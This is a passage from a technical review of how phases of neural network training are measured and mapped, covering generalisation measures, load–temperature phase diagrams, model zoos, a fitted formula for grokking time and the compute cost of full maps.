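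In the plots, susceptibilities for induction patterns also gave some early warning of the change in the model's induction scores. They began to rise slowly at about 2,000 steps, while most of the change in the scores came between 8,500 and 17,500. A simpler measure, the overlap between what one head writes and another reads, began to rise at about the same time.

These results suggest that seeds matter less at large scale when the data are rich. The bracket data are consistent with two rules, so networks can learn either one, but ordinary text contains so many patterns that help lower the loss that every network may have to learn roughly the same collection. Differences in which head does which job are then mostly differences in labelling, although having one induction head rather than two is a more substantial difference.

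The evidence for this is limited. UMAP compares tokens within one network and ignores the order of the heads, so it hides some differences by design. Wang, Baker and colleagues compared the plots mainly by eye and looked closely at only one seed. With four seeds, they could easily have missed a rarer outcome. The plots also group tokens by common patterns, so networks whose plots have the same layout could still follow different rules on rare sentences.

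### The candidates side by side

Most of the table's answers about rewriting follow from the formulas. "Uniform only" means rescaling a whole layer leaves the measure unchanged, but rescaling single neurons or directions can change it. "Untested" means the studies discussed report no direct test.

| Measure | Works without held-out data? | Unchanged by rewriting? | Separates equal training loss? | Moves before behaviour? |
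|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out or OOD accuracy | No | Yes | If outputs differ | No |
| Relative distance between two predictors | Yes | Yes | Untested | No, it measures behaviour |
| Distance irrelevance | No, uses all inputs | Yes | Yes, clock and pizza | Untested |
| Representation quality index | Yes, if the rule is known | No, unused coordinates lower it | Yes, in small models | Untested |
| Change in weights since the start | Yes | Only if the initial weights change too | Yes, lazy and condensed | Untested |
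| Condensation index | Yes | Uniform only | Only within a middle band | Unclear, weight decay may explain it |
| Concentration of activations | Yes | Uniform only | Untested | Untested |
| Selectivity | Yes, if the factors are known | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Hessian trace | Yes | No | Ambiguous, falls and then rises | Peaks before generalisation |
| Relative flatness | Yes | Yes, for rescaling | Yes, in grokking | No |
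| Neural collapse | Yes | Uniform only | No | Yes, but generalising does not need it |
| Synergy | Yes | Not always | Untested | Perhaps, in a few settings |
| Mutual information | Yes | Depends on the bins | Yes, in grokking | Turns as held-out loss improves |
| Attention similarity and entropy | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous from one reading | Not reliably |
| LLC | Yes | Yes, with a suitable sampler | Yes, if the LLCs differ | Peaks before generalisation |
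| Refined LLC | Yes | Yes, in theory | Untested for whole networks | Untested |
| Susceptibilities | Yes | Only after matching heads | Yes, bracket rules | Yes, for induction |

Relative flatness and the LLC are the best-supported measurements for telling a memorising network from a generalising one, ideally tracked through a whole run with fixed settings. The most direct way to find out which of two known rules a network has learned is still to test it on inputs where the rules disagree. Susceptibilities are more useful when nobody knows the rules in advance, because they can help identify the data on which two networks differ.

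The change in weights since the start of training is a good way to tell lazy from rich training, and selectivity is a good measure of entanglement when the experimenter knows the separate factors. The refined LLC can show how the work is divided among heads. The attention measures are best used to flag collapse, since they detect it exactly and take little compute. No measure yet gives a reliable early warning across tasks. Susceptibilities are the most promising candidate, but the evidence for them comes from one small language model.

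## Can the phases be mapped systematically?

Once a measurement separates two phases, researchers can repeat it across many settings to map where each phase occurs. Most of the maps in earlier sections cover one task and vary two settings. A general map would need axes that mean the same thing across many networks and tasks, or a formula that predicts the outcome from the settings.

### Load and temperature

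Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) proposed two such axes, load and temperature, in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*. Load is the amount of training data relative to network size, and wrong labels also raise it. Temperature is again the strength of the noise in training. They treat weight decay as a temperature-like setting, along with learning rate and batch size. In their main experiment, they trained image classifiers at many combinations of width and batch size, with five runs for each. They identified the phase from the training loss, the sharpness and two comparisons between runs.

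One comparison, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether two networks treat inputs alike. For each network, researchers make a table K of how similar its outputs are for every pair of inputs, and subtract the row and column averages. For two networks with tables K and K′,

CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij ÷ √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²).

The value is 1 when the tables are identical except for scale and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues used blends of training images as inputs because networks that fit the original images perfectly would agree on the originals anyway.

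The other comparison, mode connectivity, measures whether a path of low loss joins two trained networks. Researchers draw a curve between them in weight space and train its bends to keep the loss along it low. If E is the training error and γ* is the point on the curve where the error differs most from the average of the two ends, then

connectivity = ½ · [E(θ) + E(θ′)] − E(γ*).

Suppose the two networks have errors of 1% and 3%, and the error on the curve reaches 22%. The connectivity is −20, so a barrier separates them. If both ends have an error of 30% and the error on the curve falls to 10%, the connectivity is +20, so neither run found a good solution. A value near zero, with low loss at both ends, means the solutions are well connected.

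These measurements divide the map into phases, which here are regions of settings:

| Phase | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | Negative | Not used |
| II | High | High | Positive | Not used |
| III | Low | Low | Negative | Not used |
| IV-A | Low | Low | Near zero | Lower |
| IV-B | Low | Low | Near zero | Higher |

Test accuracy was highest in phase IV-B. Sharpness alone could not have identified this phase, since networks in phases III and IV-A were about equally flat but differed in test accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added training data, accuracy improved although sharpness rose and connectivity worsened, and only the similarity between runs changed in the expected direction.

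They also randomised 10% of the labels. Test accuracy then dipped along the border between high and low training loss. They interpret this dip as the large fluctuations that physicists expect between phases. With these labels and a constant learning rate, narrow networks in phase III did worse on test data than equally narrow ones whose noisier training never reached a low loss.

The map uses the similarity between seeds as an order parameter, but averaging over pairs can hide a split between two groups of runs. Suppose half the runs at one setting follow one rule and half follow another, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.4 between groups. The average over many pairs is 0.7, the same as if every pair had a similarity of 0.7. Similarity can also fail to distinguish the rules at all if it is measured on ordinary training data. Two bracket networks that follow different rules give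 nearly the same outputs on ordinary strings, so their similarity would be close to 1.

### Twelve collections of networks

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, tested the scheme on about 2,500 networks with 11,000 to 900 million weights. They count IV-A and IV-B separately, which makes five phases. They call the generalising one IV-A in their definitions but IV-B in their results, as Yang and colleagues do. The networks form 12 collections, or zoos. Ten contain image classifiers, either ResNets or vision transformers. Another contains language models with the GPT-2 architecture, and the last contains physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation from a loss that penalises violations of it.

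The phases appeared in all the zoos, though their boundaries differed from zoo to zoo. The transformers, for example, had a sharp transition at high temperature and low load that the ResNets lacked. The phases recurred partly because Schürholt and colleagues chose the range of settings in each zoo to make them appear. Their similar arrangement across such different tasks is more informative.

The phases also helped predict how the networks performed when reused. Phase IV networks often kept more of their accuracy after losing many of their weights, and adapted better to a related task. Averaging the weights of two networks with different seeds worked poorly where connectivity was negative, which is less surprising because both measurements depend on the loss between the two networks.

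The physics-informed networks were an exception, since the best of them had sharp minima. In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied five families of such scientific models in more detail, plotting the difficulty of the equation against the amount of training information. They found three broad regimes: low error on both training and test data, high error on both, and low training error with high test error. These regimes recurred across model families, equations and training methods.

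The link between flatness and good training does not hold in every family of models. In one family, the well-trained region had higher curvature than the poorly trained ones. In another, networks trained on a harder equation reached flatter regions but had a higher loss, because they had stalled on a plateau. The largest curvature was about 10 in an image classifier, but over 1,000 in some physics-informed networks. A sharpness threshold that works for images would therefore put many well-trained scientific models in the wrong phase.

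### Three phases of SGD

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, used the scale of the initial weights, σ, as one axis instead of load. Their other axis is the temperature T, the learning rate divided by the batch size. They trained a small network to imitate a teacher network with the same architecture. The network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and they trained only the 512 weights between those layers. They tested 12 values each of T and σ and trained 100 networks at every combination, or 14,400 in all.

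They found three phases:

- In the ordered phase, with low temperature and small initial weights, the network learns the teacher's features.
- In the jammed phase, with low temperature and large initial weights, training makes very slow progress.
- In the high-temperature phase, noise erases the network's memory of its initial weights but also prevents it from learning.

The jammed phase comes from the activation function, tanh, which is steep near zero and flat far from it. If a neuron's input is random with a variance below ½, its outputs form a single peak around zero. Above ½ the peak splits in two, and the two peaks move towards −1 and 1 as the variance grows. Outputs near −1 and 1 come from the flat parts of the function, where the gradients almost vanish. ReLU has no upper limit, so the phases of ReLU networks may be arranged differently.

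The singular values of the trained weight matrix behave differently in each phase. In the ordered phase they settle at the teacher's values. At high temperature they spread ever further apart, and in the jammed phase they start far apart and barely move. Park and colleagues squared them and followed the average gap S between neighbouring values. Apart from random jitter,

dS/dt = K + V · T/S.

K describes the pull of the gradient. Near a minimum, K is negative and the pull draws the values together. V describes the gradient noise, which pushes them apart. The gap grows when T/S is larger than −K/V, a ratio of signal to noise. This condition gives the border of the high-temperature phase, but K and V have to be measured at the end of training, so the formula is more useful for explaining the border afterward than for predicting it.

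Park and colleagues drew the border as three lines, marking where 68%, 95% and 99.7% of the networks met the condition for settling. This is closer to what a phase diagram needs when different seeds give different outcomes. But their phases describe only whether training works, so the map would not distinguish a network that memorises from one that generalises if both settled.

### A formula for the time to generalise

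In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Anish Kataria fitted a formula for how long networks take to generalise. The experiment covered 384 configurations: two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), three network widths, and four values each of the training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Each configuration had one seed and at most 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems. For these, the number of steps was roughly

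T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64),

where T now stands for time, H for the width, D for the fraction of the table used for training, η for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay. The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.732). Adding interactions between the settings and a term for the task raises this to 82%.

Doubling the training fraction cuts the time to about a quarter, and Kataria concludes that data matter most. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

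| Setting | Range tested | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | 0.3 to 0.97 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

Over the ranges tested, weight decay mattered almost as much as the training fraction. The fraction cannot double once it is above 0.5. It also measures how much of one table the network is trained on, not the variety of sources that mattered in the in-context learning experiments.

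Pracher and colleagues' theory predicts a generalisation time proportional to 1/(ηλ), which would make the exponents for learning rate and weight decay both −1. The fitted exponents are smaller in magnitude. One possible reason is that the fit leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Most of them had a weight decay below 1.0, so leaving them out makes generalisation under weak weight decay look faster than it is.

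### A map of possible solutions

The maps so far require many training runs. Dmitry Vaintrob's *The generalization phase diagram* describes a different kind of map, which plots the error allowed in a solution against the size of the smallest program that stays within that error. Vaintrob defines the diagram for a task, but hopes eventually to extract a similar one from a single trained network by sampling weights near the trained ones.

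In Vaintrob's example, the input is a string of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters, and the answer is 1 if the string begins with a listed prefix. The list contains n^(k−1) prefixes of each length k, from one letter to ten. A random string begins with a particular prefix of k letters with probability 1/n^k, so the prefixes of each length together match 1/n of all strings. The table gives the results for n = 100, ignoring small factors.

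| Program | Prefixes stored | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Checks one-letter prefixes | 1 | 9% |
| Checks up to two letters | 101 | 8% |
| Checks up to three letters | 10,101 | 7% |
| Checks all ten lengths | About 10¹⁸ | 0% |

Each additional percentage point of accuracy requires about 100 times as much storage as the one before. As accuracy rises, the best program changes qualitatively when no short prefixes are left to store and it has to start storing longer ones. Vaintrob compares these changes to phase transitions.

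The amount of training data limits how far the diagram extends. With a million training examples, storing a three-letter prefix corrects one example on average, which is no better than memorising that example. Longer prefixes correct even fewer, so beyond three letters, memorising individual examples works better than generalising by learning prefixes.

An important limit, which Vaintrob acknowledges, is that training may be unable to find the smallest program in a reasonable time, as happens with some parity tasks. The diagram shows which solutions are efficient, but predicting where a run ends also requires taking the path of training into account.

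### Blurred borders and chosen thresholds

To show that a border is sharp, researchers have to repeat the mapping at several system sizes, which takes a lot of compute. Bi and colleagues needed 6,500 runs for the first sweep of one border along one axis. It is also unclear what to enlarge in a general network. Park and colleagues leave this test to future work, because simply widening a network pushes it towards lazy training, where the behaviour they want to study disappears.

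Without such a test, a border may only reflect the threshold that defines it. In the scientific models, Wang and colleagues drew the borders at percentiles of the errors and checked that moderate changes to the percentiles did not remove them. But a percentile splits almost any map into low and high parts, even when the error changes gradually. Wang and colleagues also set the thresholds separately for each training method. For one equation, a stricter way of enforcing the physics seemed to double the difficulty that networks could handle, but the training-loss threshold for that method was nearly nine times as high, so part of the improvement might come from the threshold.

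Time limits have a similar effect. If Kataria's formula held beyond 150,000 steps, doubling the limit would lower the weight decay at the border to about a third of its value. Every run had the same limit, so the experiment cannot test Kataria's conjecture that the border is a fixed threshold.

Where seeds disagree, each point on the map is the proportion of runs that generalise, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. If the true proportion is half, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three seeds and 5 points with 100. With three seeds, there is also a one in four chance that all the runs agree, so that the outcome seems not to depend on the seed. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found that the time to generalise usually varied by about 8%, rising to 18% near the border. Five seeds are enough to measure this spread in timing but too few to measure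 proportions.

### What a full map would cost

A map covering five settings, such as learning rate, batch size, weight decay, initial weight scale and amount of data, at six values each would have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, or 777,600 runs with 100 seeds for each. The grid would still be coarse. If weight decay ran from 0.0001 to 10, neighbouring values would differ by a factor of ten. Using twelve values per setting would multiply the number of runs by 32.

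For a toy network that trains in one minute, 777,600 runs would take 540 days on one processor, or less than a week on 100. Schürholt and colleagues trained about 2,500 larger networks in 30 days on 16 H100 GPUs. At that rate, the full map would take about 26 years on the same hardware. Computing sharpness, similarity and connectivity took them another 14 days, so measuring the phases would add almost 50% to the training time.

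Merging axes would reduce the number of runs the most. If only load and temperature mattered, testing six values of each with 100 seeds per combination would take just 3,600 runs. Yang and colleagues found similar maps when they replaced batch size with learning rate or weight decay, which supports merging them. But Kataria's results suggest that the merger loses information, at least about timing. Every run used the full training set at each step, so there was no batch noise, yet the learning rate and weight decay still changed the time to generalise. More data and a wider network also both made networks generalise sooner, though they should have opposite effects if load were all that mattered.

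Researchers can also use fewer seeds where the outcome is clear. Running ten seeds for every combination would take 77,760 runs. If a fifth of the combinations gave mixed results and received 90 more seeds each, the total would be about 218,000 runs, or 28% of the number needed for 100 seeds everywhere. But ten seeds can miss rare outcomes. If one run in ten ends differently, ten seeds will miss this 35% of the time. The saving also shrinks when mixed outcomes are common, as they were in the deeper bracket networks.

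Theory might replace some of the runs. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculated borders from a single training step. In their simplest model, a linear network learns from a teacher, and a step with learning rate ε replaces the weights W with (1 − ε)W + εW*, where W* are the teacher's weights. The random part shrinks while the teacher's signal grows. The signal first stands out from the random part after

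t = −ln(1 + r^¼ σ) ÷ ln(1 − ε)

steps, where σ sets the size of the initial weights and r is the ratio of outputs to inputs. For r = ½ and σ = 1, this takes one step at a learning rate of 0.46 and about six steps at 0.1. In tanh networks, the borders calculated for the first step still separated the phases fairly well after 75 steps, although the region where learning succeeds had grown. It is less clear that one step could predict grokking, where the important change may come thousands of steps later.

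Another shortcut is to predict the measurements from simple statistics of the weights, such as each layer's average. Schürholt and colleagues tried this on four collections of ResNet-18 networks. The statistics explained 54 to 92% of the variation in test accuracy, but only 13 to 46% in similarity between runs. Predictions of connectivity were good on one data set and worse than guessing the average on another. The shortcut could help choose which settings to study, but would not replace the measurements.

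### Maps of larger networks

The GPT-2 zoo is the closest of these maps to a modern language model. Its networks trained on 2.29 billion tokens of web text, and their average loss was 0.91 on the training text but 5.97 on test text. Many had overfitted badly, whereas developers of large language models usually try to avoid repeating text often enough to cause this. Schürholt and colleagues argue that the phases should carry over to much larger models if the data grow in proportion, because scaling laws relate model size to data. But those laws predict average loss, and two models with the same loss can follow different rules.

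Yang and colleagues also mapped the phases of transformers that translate German into English. Connectivity stayed negative even at the largest width they tried, so these networks never reached phase IV. A network may thus need to be quite large for its task before all the phases appear.

These larger maps show where training succeeds and where networks overfit, but not which rule a network has learned. A language model also learns a great many rules at once. Vaintrob expects the diagram for an advanced model to combine millions of overlapping behaviours, and expects that a single change, such as learning the irregular verbs, would not produce a visible bump.
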